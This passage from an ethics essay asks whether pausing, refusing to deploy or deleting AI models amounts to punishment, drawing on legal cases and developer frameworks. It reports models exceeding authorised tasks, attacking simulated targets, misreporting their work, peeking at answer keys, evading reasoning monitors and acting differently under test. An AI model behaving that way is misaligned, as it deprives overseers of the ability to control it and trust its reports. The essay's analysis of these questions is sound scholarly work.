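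The philosophers Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), like Bradley and Saad, argue that AI safety and AI welfare may be in tension. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, think the two can also support each other. They use "functional welfare" to mean states that resemble doing well or badly and affect what a model does, whether or not the model feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of the open model Gemma 3, it showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules. In one comparison, rejection raised the rate at which it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own worked solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

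If these preliminary results hold up, developers have a practical reason to avoid retraining methods that work like constant rejection. The moral problem remains, because a model that shows less frustration after training may be better off, or it may resemble Schwitzgebel's contented servant, who stopped complaining because someone removed the disposition to complain.

The simplest defence of retraining is that the model has no prior claim to its current values. The developer chose the training that produced them, without the model's consent. If the developer was entitled to give the model a tendency to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, it seems odd that the developer should need permission to remove it. Any objection the model might have to being changed comes from training just as much as Emma's consent does, so Bradley and Saad cannot dismiss her consent for that reason alone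 and still treat a refusal as authoritative.

If the defence rests only on where values come from, it would justify too much. People also get many of their values from an upbringing they did not choose, but parents who formed their daughter's mind when she was three are not thereby entitled to rewrite it when she is 30. By then she has made the values her own by reflecting on them and building a life around them. Emma's makers began with something that hardly had beliefs or desires, so it is difficult to say whose values they could have overridden at that stage.

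The paused model is probably closer to the beginning than to the daughter of 30. No customer has used it, it has no projects of its own as far as anyone knows, and its developer could have done the same retraining a month earlier and called it the last stage of training. A developer would have a weaker case for retraining a model that had worked for years with a continuous memory and gave stable, considered reasons for wanting to stay as it was.

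## Denial of privilege by not deploying

A developer that cannot tell whether retraining has worked can decline to release the model. The fifth defender of the pause in the invented case would have accepted this from the start, because in that defender's view the model never had a claim to run. A university can reject an applicant without accusing him of anything or showing that he would endanger the other students. If deployment is like a university place, a developer can justify refusing it on the basis of a prediction much more easily than it could justify punishing or confining anyone.

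### Permissions and claims

People use the word "right" both for what they are free to do and for what others owe them. Wesley Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) gives the standard account of the difference. If a landowner has a *claim* that her neighbor stay off her land, the neighbor has a duty to stay off. When she walks on the land herself, she uses a *privilege*, which means that she has no duty to stay off. Her privilege alone does not oblige anyone else to do anything.

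Hohfeld imagines that the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to let him. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who grips the dish so tightly that he can't get at it doesn't wrong him either. He has a privilege of eating the salad but no claim to it.

Privileges also hold between particular people. If a man owns a salad but has contracted with his neighbor never to eat it, he has lost the privilege of eating it with respect to the neighbor but kept it with respect to everyone else. Similarly, a developer that has promised an insurer not to release a model might still be free to release it as far as the government is concerned.

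A permission replaces a duty with a privilege. Hohfeld quotes an English case of 1673, in which the court explained that a license transfers no property and only makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful, such as hunting in another man's park. A license to hunt there doesn't oblige the owner to supply deer.

A privilege to do something doesn't by itself create a claim on other people. In 1901 Lord Lindley, an English judge, started from a man's liberty to deal with willing customers and concluded that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld objected that the duty doesn't follow from the liberty. Whether people should have such a duty is a question of justice and policy, and needs its own argument. Likewise, even if no law forbids a model to run, it doesn't follow that anybody has to run it.

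### Refusing, letting lapse and revoking

A man may have no fishing license because the authority refused his application, because last year's license ran out, or because the authority revoked his current one in June. A refusal leaves him where he was. When a license runs out, he loses a freedom, but he knew the date and could plan for it. Revocation is harsher because it ends a permission he may have expected to keep until December.

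Revoking a permission requires what Hohfeld calls a power, the ability to change a legal relation by choice. The person who holds the permission may have some protection against that power, which Hohfeld calls an immunity, as a tenured professor does against dismissal. Most licenses give their holders only a little immunity.

A developer refuses deployment when it finishes a model and doesn't release it. It lets permission lapse when a trial ends on the announced date, and it revokes permission when it withdraws a model that customers are still using. In the invented case, no customer has used the model, so not deploying it would be a refusal.

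### Why a refusal needs no wrong

The argument for refusing on a forecast is short:

1. Withholding something from someone wrongs him only if he was owed it.
2. Nobody owes an AI system deployment.
3. So refusing to deploy a system does not wrong it, whatever it has or hasn't done.

The first premise is too simple. An employer doesn't owe any particular applicant a job, but she wrongs an applicant if she rejects him because of his race, since he has a claim to a fair decision. A refusal therefore needs a reason that bears on how well the applicant would do what he is asking permission to do. Poor eyesight is such a reason for refusing someone a pilot's license, and a forecast that a model will open files without permission is such a reason for not deploying it, so neither refusal is a wrong.

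The second premise seems legally sound. Hohfeld quotes Baron Alderson, an English judge, who said in 1856 that a trader in a free country has the privilege of running his business as he chooses, as long as he breaks no law. That privilege presumably includes deciding not to sell a model.

The second premise is less secure morally, because the developer made the model. Parents can't treat their daughter's meals as a privilege, because they owe her what she needs, but they don't owe her a job in the family shop. Similarly, if a model is a moral patient, its developer might owe it decent treatment, and perhaps the preservation of its weights, as Alexander and Simon suggest, without owing it deployment. One could object that running is the only life a model has. But a model that has hardly run isn't somewhere waiting to live, and few people think we wrong those we decide not to create. The objection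 has more force for a system that has run for years and has projects to finish.

Refusal also shifts the burden of proof. An examiner can deny a pilot's license without showing that the applicant would crash, because the applicant has to show that he can fly.

Suppose that the developer retrains the paused model and requires it to overstep in fewer than one long task in 1,000. The retrained model then completes 500 new test tasks without overstepping. A model that overstepped in one task in 200, five times the permitted rate, would still have about an 8% chance of doing the same. The developer would need to run about 3,000 tasks before a model that overstepped in exactly one task in 1,000 had only a 5% chance of completing them all without overstepping.

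After 500 clean tasks, a defender of incapacitation has little recent evidence of danger and might have to let the model run. Someone who thinks of deployment as a privilege can fairly ask for the other 2,500. Both assume that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model can't tell them apart. The burden of proof can also become unreasonable. A developer that demanded proof that the model would overstep less than once in ten million tasks would need about 30 million clean ones, which would amount to a ban.

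Incapacitation is harder to justify than denial of privilege because it takes away something its subject already has. An examiner who finds that a man can't see well enough to fly can refuse him a license and let him go home. Locking him in a cell on the same evidence would prevent the same number of crashes, but it would also take away freedom he already had.

Refusing to deploy a model and pausing it can be physically identical, since both leave the model switched off. The difference depends on what the model was entitled to beforehand. People are free by default and don't need permission to walk down the street. It is hard to say what the default is for a model that runs only when someone pays for the electricity. The more we think it has a claim to run, the more refusing to run it at all looks like confinement.

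### Licenses in American courts

The U.S. Supreme Court has long distinguished losing a permission from being punished. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the defendant was a doctor who had received a ten-year prison sentence in 1878 for performing an abortion. New York later made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to practice medicine, and prosecuted him when he kept seeing patients. He argued that the state was punishing him again for the old offense. The Court disagreed, six to three, saying that a state may require its doctors to have good character and may treat a conviction as evidence of bad character.

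Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, pointing out that Hawker might have become a new man since 1878 and that the law made no allowance for this. This is a strong objection to the New York law, but less clearly one to using the conviction as evidence. A developer that refused even to test a new model because an older one had misbehaved would face the same objection.

In *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938), a jury had acquitted the banker Charles Mitchell of evading income tax, but the government still demanded the tax plus an extra 50% for fraud. The Supreme Court held that the extra 50% was a civil measure, so the acquittal didn't prevent it. Justice Louis Brandeis remarked that one kind of sanction, the "revocation of a privilege voluntarily granted", is typically free of any punitive element. Mitchell had lost no privilege, however, so the remark did not decide his case.

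It mattered more in *Hudson v. United States* (1997). Federal regulators had accused John Hudson and two other Oklahoma bankers of arranging loans to other people that were really for Hudson's benefit. The three paid penalties and agreed to stay out of banking unless the regulators allowed them back. When prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, they argued that they had already been punished. The Court cited Brandeis and held that both the penalties and the ban were civil. It accepted that such a ban may deter other bankers, but said that this was not enough to make the ban a criminal punishment.

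Courts can therefore treat the loss of a permission as something other than punishment, even when it ends a career. The three cases give less support for denying permission on a forecast alone, because in each the government was responding to something it said the man had done. Ordinary licensing supports it better, since examiners routinely fail learner drivers for how they would probably drive, without asking whether they have ever caused an accident.

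### When people come to depend on a privilege

In 1892 a policeman in New Bedford, Massachusetts, lost his job over his political activities and went to court. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a state judge, wrote that the man might have a constitutional right to talk politics but had no constitutional right to be a policeman. The law professor William Van Alstyne attacked this reasoning in *The Demise of the Right-Privilege Distinction in Constitutional Law* (1968). By then, governments supplied many people with jobs, licenses, housing or welfare. If these counted only as privileges and officials could attach any condition to them, officials could control speech, religion and much else that the Constitution protects.

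In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to give people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments, even if the payments were called a privilege. The Court reasoned that people who qualified under the law were entitled to the payments, and that a family that lost them by mistake might have nothing to live on while it appealed.

Later decisions gave more protection to a permission that had not yet expired than to the hope of a new one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had threatened to suspend a clergyman's driving license after a child rode her bicycle into his car. He needed the car to reach his congregations, and the Court held that the state could not suspend the license without considering whether he might be at fault. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university had declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract. The Court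 held that he had no right to a hearing because nothing had entitled him to a second year.

These rules bind governments, not private developers, but the reasons behind them also apply to a widely used AI system. If a company has rebuilt its payroll around a model and the developer withdraws the model overnight because of a new flag, the company may be unable to pay its staff on time. It has a fair claim to some warning, and perhaps to an explanation, unless the danger is too urgent for either.

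The claim belongs to the company, though, and the model does not obviously gain anything from having been popular. Hohfeld quotes a New York judge who said that a person permitted to use someone else's land never acquires an interest in it, however long he uses it. *Goldberg* is consistent with that, because the families' entitlement came from the eligibility rules, not from the number of payments they had received. By that reasoning, a developer that publishes a standard and promises to deploy every model that meets it would do more to create an entitlement than one that runs the same model for five years without such a promise.

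Van Alstyne's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that "it was only a privilege" can excuse an arbitrary or sudden decision, but it doesn't show that a permission can be withdrawn only after a wrong. The city could stop a family's welfare payments if someone in the family found a well-paid job, even though no one had done anything wrong. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by approving new models for a fixed term, after which they must pass the tests again.

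### Who holds the privilege

The discussion so far has treated the model as the applicant, but in law the applicant would be the developer. Hohfeld discusses an ordinance that lets a town constable kill any dog without a collar. Another scholar had observed that the dogs have no legal duty to wear collars. Hohfeld explained that the ordinance removes the duty the constable would otherwise have to the dog's owner not to kill the dog. The dog's life is at stake, but the legal relation is between the constable and the owner.

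An AI agent needs several permissions before it can open a file. The state allows a company to sell the agent, the company allows customers to run it, and a customer allows it to open some files and not others. The last permission is often vague. Kolt considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is unclear whether the agent may choose any site, when it has to ask the user, and whether it may delegate part of the work to another agent. Under the common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, and it isn't obvious that software can agree to anything.

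If the developer holds the permission to sell, a regulator's refusal to approve an AI system is like refusing to approve a car with bad brakes. The car has done nothing wrong, and the manufacturer may not have either. Because the party that loses the permission is a company, the regulator doesn't need to know whether the AI system has interests, and the American licensing cases apply directly.

When a developer shelves its own model, however, nobody refuses the developer anything. It is exercising Baron Alderson's privilege of running its business as it chooses. Only the model or the customers could miss out on a permission. Customers had no claim to a product that hadn't been released to them, and the model can miss out only if it has interests. For most purposes today, "denial of privilege" therefore means that the developer didn't owe anyone the release.

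### Risk and infringement in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act largely separates restriction from punishment. Authorities can restrict some systems because of the risk they present, but they can fine a company only for an infringement.

| Article | What the authority must find | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's requirements | Order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it |
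| 82 | A high-risk system presents a risk although it complies with the Act | Order the company to remove the risk |
| 93 | For general-purpose models, that a measure is necessary and appropriate | Request compliance, safeguards against a serious risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 99 | An infringement of the Act | Impose a fine, at most €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |
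| 101 | An intentional or negligent infringement by the provider of a general-purpose model | Impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. National authorities apply the first two articles, and the European Commission deals with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

Article 82 is the clearest example of a measure that rests on a prediction. It lets the authority step in when a system threatens someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the company has obeyed every rule. Article 79 also starts from a suspected risk, but the authority can order a correction only if it also finds that the system breaks the rules. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards because of an EU-wide risk only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.

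Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company that refuses its request to restrict a model. The fine is for something the company has done, even though the request may have been based on a forecast. Similarly, a driver who loses his license because of failing eyesight commits an offence only if he keeps driving.

The Act also places the burden of proof differently for different products. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, a company will have to assess such a system against them before selling it. A general-purpose model needs no advance approval, so the Commission has to find a reason to act after the model is on the market.

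### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers have written their own rules about when to release a model. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to track dangerous capabilities and plan how it would respond as they appeared. The earliest frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also focused mainly on capabilities.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, as Astra can, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. An entirely obedient model could meet either condition.

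Developers rarely refuse to release a model because it has crossed a threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before a model at the High level could be released. A model at the Critical level also needed safeguards during development. A developer can therefore follow its framework and still release a model more dangerous than any it has released before.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

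In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model it was preparing, though it had not yet shown that the model had them. It treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Like an examiner, it required evidence that the model lacked these capabilities, rather than evidence that it had them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and described it in the system card as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the company limited the model's cybersecurity work to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. OpenAI based these limits on the model's capabilities and planned to give wider access later to trusted users in a program called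 Daybreak.

AISI's pre-release tests also gave evidence about Astra's disposition. They were run in simulations, without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorized attack on a simulated software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway because it thought the action was harmless. AISI noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of this behavior, which would make the results a poorer guide to real use.

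At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work.

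Jain described the model as an examiner would, without assigning blame. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the problem was not simply the model's greater power. OpenAI had made it less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized behavior, which makes the fault look like a side effect of training. OpenAI also said that a different model had got around its internet restrictions during training on September 20. OpenAI therefore shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the disposition it showed in tests, and did not need to decide whether its conduct there was wrong.

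The two decisions are hard to compare. OpenAI released a model that had often attacked simulated targets and, within a month, held back its successor for overstepping. The company might reasonably reply that AISI had tested the first model without the safeguards customers would get, and that the second was worse by OpenAI's own measures. But if refusing to deploy a model is fair only when the refusal rests on a relevant reason, the developer should apply the same standard to the next model. Outsiders can't check whether it does when the company publishes its decision but not the standard.

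OpenAI did not treat the failure as a reason to withhold every model in the family. On October 26 it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of the same generation. The report included tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI had also expanded the uses of GPT-6 Astra itself. On September 29, it added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that is safe enough to answer questions may not be safe enough to run continuously without supervision, so each new use arguably needs its own permission.

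On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after refusing to deploy GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI neither withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a fixed term nor reconsidered releasing it.

It is less clear that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the standard GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI compared the new model with the older GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

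The quoted findings also include more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, and in some tests a better ability to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to be of little use soon where it matters most. He may be too pessimistic, because he grants that monitoring both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But if the developer bears the burden of proof, better test awareness counts against release even when the scores stay the same, because the model may behave well only when it knows it is being tested.

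## How to tell which aim a measure serves

OpenAI explained its refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra as an examiner would, but a company that wanted to punish a model could give the same explanation. Unlike a precaution, a punishment requires a wrong. A developer that pauses a model out of anger therefore has a reason to call the pause a precaution, since nobody will then ask it to show that the model was guilty.

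In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Zedner warns about the opposite mistake. She sees some merit in the word "pre-punishment" because it at least acknowledges that measures called preventive can be punitive. But a measure can be painful, or take away someone's liberty, without being justifiable as punishment. Showing that a precaution is really a punishment raises an objection to it, and we still have to ask what its target did to deserve it.

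### Tests from the courts

American law has treated the loss of citizenship both as regulation and as punishment. In 1958 the Supreme Court let Congress take citizenship from Americans who voted in foreign elections, because their votes might embarrass the country abroad. On the same day it refused to let Congress do the same to wartime deserters. Justice William Brennan, who voted with the majority both times, admitted that it was "paradoxical" to protect deserters, who had committed a serious crime, but not voters who had committed none.

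In *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that automatically took citizenship from people who left the country, or stayed away, to avoid the draft. The Court decided that this was a punishment, so Congress could not impose it without a trial. Most of the evidence was politicians' own statements. Members of Congress had called an 1865 version of the law a "penalty", and when the Attorney General proposed the newer version in 1944, he wrote about dealing with draft evaders and did not mention any benefit to the war effort.

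The Court also listed seven factors for cases in which the legislature's purpose is less obvious. They were not written with software in mind, but most of them have a counterpart in a pause:

| What the Court asks | A corresponding fact about a pause |
|---|---|
| Does the measure impose a disability or restraint? | The model cannot run |
| Have people historically regarded it as punishment? | Pausing software has almost no such history |
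| Does it apply only to those with a guilty state of mind? | The developer pauses only models that knew they were overstepping |
| Does it promote retribution and deterrence? | The developer hopes that the pause will warn other models |
| Is the conduct already a crime? | The developer's rules already forbid what the model did |
| Does it have a rational connection to some other purpose? | The pause prevents violations while engineers look for the fault |
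| Is it excessive for that other purpose? | The pause continues after the engineers have removed the fault |

The Court warned that the factors "may often point in differing directions" and did not say how much each one counts. A pause that prevents violations and also warns other models would satisfy both the fourth and sixth factors.

Later American courts have given more weight to the label. Under *Hudson*, the case of the Oklahoma bankers, a court first asks whether the legislature preferred to call the measure civil or criminal. The majority required "the clearest proof" before it would override a civil label. A separate U.S. Supreme Court opinion objected that judges have simply applied the seven factors. Whatever the right rule for legislatures, there is less reason to defer to a company, which labels its own decision and may benefit from the label it chooses.

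European judges defer less. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of M., whom a German court had sentenced in 1986 to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery. The German court had also ordered preventive detention to follow the sentence. The law then limited such detention to ten years, but Germany abolished the limit in 1998, even for people it was already detaining, and M. stayed locked up after his ten years ended in 2001. If the detention was a penalty, Germany had unlawfully increased it after the crime.

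Germany replied that a prison sentence responds to guilt and preventive detention only to danger. The judges said they must be free to "go behind appearances". M. lived in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, with a few privileges such as wearing his own clothes. A criminal court had ordered his detention because of a conviction, and the detention no longer had a maximum length. Detainees like him got almost no help in becoming less dangerous beyond what ordinary long-term prisoners received. The judges concluded the detention was a penalty.

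The lack of help is the most revealing of these facts, because a state that detains a man only because he is dangerous ought to be trying to make him safe to release. It doesn't prove that anyone wanted M. to suffer. Germany said it had no separate facilities partly for economic reasons, and officials can neglect people without meaning to punish them, though for M. the result was much the same.

M.'s detention would still have needed justification even if no one had called it a "penalty". The European Convention on Human Rights permits some detention to prevent an offence, but the judges held that the offence must be specific, particularly as to its time, place and victims. A general fear that M. would reoffend did not qualify. The 3% forecast for the paused model would also fail that standard, because it is not about any particular file, day or victim.

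Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had approved the abolition of the ten-year limit in 2004, changed its position in response. Its *Provisions on preventive detention unconstitutional* (2011) explains why it rejected the whole system. Preventive detention rests only on a prediction and imposes a "special sacrifice" on the detainee for everyone else's safety, so the state must spare him every burden beyond the loss of liberty. The court called this the distance requirement, because detention must be visibly different from prison. Detainees must have separate buildings, therapy that gives them a realistic prospect of release, an enforceable right to that therapy, and court review at least once a year.

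Suppose two developers each pause a model for six months. The first saves everything the model needs to continue, has engineers look for the fault, and asks someone outside the team to review the pause every month. The second switches its model off and does nothing more. Both pauses prevent the model from opening anyone's files, but only the first developer is acting as if it wants the pause to end.

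In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights considered the reformed system. A German court had convicted Ilnseher in 1999 and ordered his preventive detention in 2012. By the summer of 2013 he was in a new center, where he had a 15-square-meter room with a kitchen unit and staff were offering him individual therapy. The Court held by a majority that his detention at that time was not a penalty (European Court of Human Rights, *Subsequent preventive detention of convicted murder did not violate the Convention*, 2018). It accepted that the same court order can be a penalty in one period and not in another, because the authorities may change how they carry it out.

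The decisive factors for the judges were the rule that Germany could detain someone in Ilnseher's position only if he had a mental disorder, and the treatment it offered for that disorder. Better rooms and care were not enough on their own. The judges said that preventive detention remains a penalty for dangerous offenders whom the state doesn't detain for such treatment. One could object that Ilnseher's detention still depended on his conviction and had no maximum length. Developers can still take a useful warning from the judgment, because a precautionary pause can become a penalty if everyone stops working on the fault.

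### Four questions about an AI measure

Judges devised these tests for people, and some of them depend on features of criminal law that a developer's decisions lack. Four simpler questions keep most of what is useful:

1. Would the measure end if the risk ended?
2. Would the developer do the same to an equally risky system that had done nothing?
3. Is the measure harsher than prevention needs?
4. Does the developer mean it to condemn the system?

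The first question separates a quarantine from a prison term, which continues even after the prisoner has reformed. A developer can answer it in advance by writing down which test results would end the pause.

The words "equally risky" matter in the second question. A developer may reasonably treat a model that has broken into a company's servers more strictly than one that hasn't, because the break-in is evidence about what it will do next. But if tests show that both models are equally likely to break into servers in the future, pausing only the first is harder to explain.

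The third question is about excess, which can also come from haste. On the first night of an incident, engineers may shut down ten models because they don't yet know which one is responsible. If the other nine are still off two months after the engineers have identified the responsible one, haste no longer explains the excess.

The fourth question requires evidence of what people intended, such as memos and announcements from the time of the decision. Saying that a model "failed our tests for staying within its authority" describes a fault, while saying that it "betrayed our users and will never run again" expresses the condemnation that, for Feinberg, distinguishes punishment from a mere penalty.

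The answers one would expect depend on the aim:

| Aim | Ends with the risk? | Same for an equally risky system that had done nothing? | Harsher than prevention needs? | Condemns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Deterrence | Not necessarily | Only if the threat covers predicted acts | Often | Not necessarily |
| Incapacitation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correction | Yes | Yes | No | No |
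| Denial of privilege | When the system meets the standard | Yes | Possibly, since the system has to prove itself | No |

The table doesn't distinguish incapacitation from correction, because that requires checking whether anyone is retraining the model during the pause. It also separates deterrence from retribution only roughly, because a developer that wants to deter other models might well use the language of blame.

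No single feature of a measure settles which aim it serves. When a vet puts down a rabid dog, the measure is permanent, but she isn't punishing the dog. She would do the same to a rabid dog that had never bitten anyone, she has no milder way of protecting people, and she doesn't blame the dog.

### Deleting a model after an incident

Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital's computers during a task and corrupts some records. The developer stops every running copy and moves the weights to an offline computer in a locked room. Its security team reports that this is as safe as deleting them. A week later, the board orders the team to delete the weights anyway and announces that the company has taken the strongest possible measure to protect the public.

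Deletion is permanent, so the measure would not end if the risk ended. If engineers found a way to fix the fault next month, they could not use it on the deleted system.

To answer the second question, suppose the developer has another model in the same room. Tests predict that it would attack hospitals just as often and do as much damage, but it has never attacked one. The board keeps it, hoping that retraining will succeed. Since the models are equally dangerous and equally secure, the board is treating them differently because of what one of them did. If the board had deleted both, its decision would look more like a general policy of deleting dangerous models, though that might still be foolish.

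Deletion is also harsher than necessary for prevention, because we are assuming that storage is just as safe. It may even make prevention harder. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Anthropic could rerun the situation and measure how often the model did harm. A developer that had deleted its model could not run this test, and might never learn whether the weights or the instructions were at fault.

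The announcement mentions only protection. But suppose the minutes of the board meeting record one director saying that a model that attacks a hospital "doesn't deserve to exist", and nobody discussing whether storage was safe. The minutes would resemble the Attorney General's letter of 1944, which was about what should happen to draft evaders, not what the country would gain. All four answers would then suggest that the board was punishing the model, so the board would need to show that the model committed a wrong and could deserve to be destroyed for it. If the model is an ordinary machine that cannot deserve anything, the board has not wronged it but has destroyed evidence for no good reason.

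The board could reply that storage is never completely safe. Someone might steal the weights, or a future chief executive might restart the model because it was profitable. If so, the security team was wrong and deletion does prevent some harm. How much it prevents depends on how likely these events are and how much damage they would do. If thieves had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights each year, and the stolen model would do $1 billion of damage, the expected cost of storage would be $100,000 a year. Keeping the model for research might well be worth more than that. If the stolen model would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, and the case for deletion would be much stronger.

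This reply has to apply to the other model too. If the board worries about theft but leaves an equally dangerous model in the same room, a thief could take that one instead. Deleting only the model with the bad record would then do little to protect the public.

Theft and misuse also have milder remedies. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people outside the company, so that restarting the model would require the agreement of at least three. The keyholders could destroy the key later if the danger grew, which would have the same effect as deletion if the encryption held and no other copies existed. But they could also be careless or corrupt. If the company were going bankrupt and a court might sell its assets to anyone who could pay, deletion could be the only safe choice. A board that deleted all its dangerous models for that reason would be acting like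 the vet.

### What people want when AI causes harm

A board that deletes a model may also be responding to public anger. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports the best-known survey on the subject, which is now several years old. Gabriel Lima and colleagues recruited 3,315 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The researchers randomly varied whether the story attributed the act to an AI program, a robot or a human, and whether it described that agent as supervised or completely autonomous.

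Participants then rated the agent on four-point scales, which apparently ran from 0 to 3. The averages were as follows:

| | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines less than the humans, but still quite a lot given how little awareness they thought the machines had. They treated AI programs and robots much the same. They also thought the people and companies connected with the machines, such as manufacturers, deserved punishment, so they weren't simply shifting the blame onto the machines.

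Those who read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a five-point scale where negative numbers meant disagreement. They disagreed that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deterrence (−0.75), and agreed less strongly that the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, gave similar results.

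Participants who had more faith in reform did not want more punishment (the correlation was −0.02), which suggests that people don't just mean "reprogram" when they say "punish". Those who thought punishment would deter machines did want somewhat more of it (0.34), as did those who thought it would achieve retribution (0.28). The desire to punish was therefore partly connected to these two aims, though most participants wanted punishment even without expecting it to achieve them.

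The survey is limited because its stories were short and imaginary, and many participants assigned the machines no punishment. Participants also answered before most people had talked with a chatbot that could apologize and explain itself. People who have done so may think AI systems are more aware of what they do and so might want to punish them more, or less if they accept the apology.

*Till I can get my satisfaction*, by Ungless, Horne and Ross, sets out open research questions, of which the most relevant to the hospital case is whether people regard deletion as punishment. In one experiment on self-driving cars, Waytz and colleagues asked whether the engineer should be "punished" and whether the car should be "destroyed", as if these were equivalent. But destroying a car in front of its victims is more vivid than deleting a file, and some evidence suggests that people don't think switching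 a machine off harms it. In another experiment, participants hesitated to switch off a robot only if it objected that it was afraid of the dark.

People's actions may also differ from what they say. Ferdig and Mishra (2004) found that participants would give up some of their own money to reduce the reward of a computer program that had treated them unfairly, although they later recognized that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless, Horne and Ross ask whether punishment satisfies people's considered judgments or only their impulses. They also ask whether people treat robots differently from AI programs without bodies, whether blaming an AI system reduces the blame on its developer, and whether making a system seem more human changes how people want to punish it.

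They worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain angry because the response does not give them the punishment they wanted. A developer might try to close the gap by deleting a model. Deletion could comfort the hospital's patients, but it would not make them any safer than storing the model would, so the developer should not call it a safety measure.

Public opinion may still help to show what a measure communicates. Singleton (2015) argues in *What is Punishment?* that American courts should consider it when they apply the *Mendoza-Martinez* factors. Considering it also seems sensible for the fourth question, since condemnation depends partly on how an audience understands it. If almost everyone saw deletion as an execution, a board could hardly claim that its announcement carried no blame. A survey can help to identify a measure as punishment, but it can't help to justify the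 measure because it can't show that the model did anything wrong.

### When one measure serves two aims

Developers will often have more than one reason for a pause, just as states often have more than one reason for a legal measure. In *M. v. Germany*, the judges said that the aims of prison and preventive detention partly overlap, and that prevention can be one of the aims of punishment. In *Mendoza-Martinez*, the US Supreme Court looked for the main purpose and found the law "dominantly punitive". A court may need a single answer because it has to decide whether someone gets a criminal trial, but a developer can usually divide the measure and ask which reason supports each part.

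Suppose the developer in the invented case pauses its model for ten weeks. Retraining and testing will take four weeks, and the developer adds six because it believes the model knowingly opened forbidden files in the tests. Then an interpretability analysis shows that the model had recognized the tests and didn't believe that the files belonged to anyone. The model did not commit the wrong that was the reason for the extra six weeks, so the developer should restart it after four weeks if the retraining has worked. The four weeks are still justified because they didn't depend on the model's guilt.

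The developer may keep the extra six weeks if it discovers a new reason for them, such as retraining taking longer than expected, but not by just renaming them. The new reason has to determine the new length. If retraining needs two more weeks, the pause should last six weeks, not ten.

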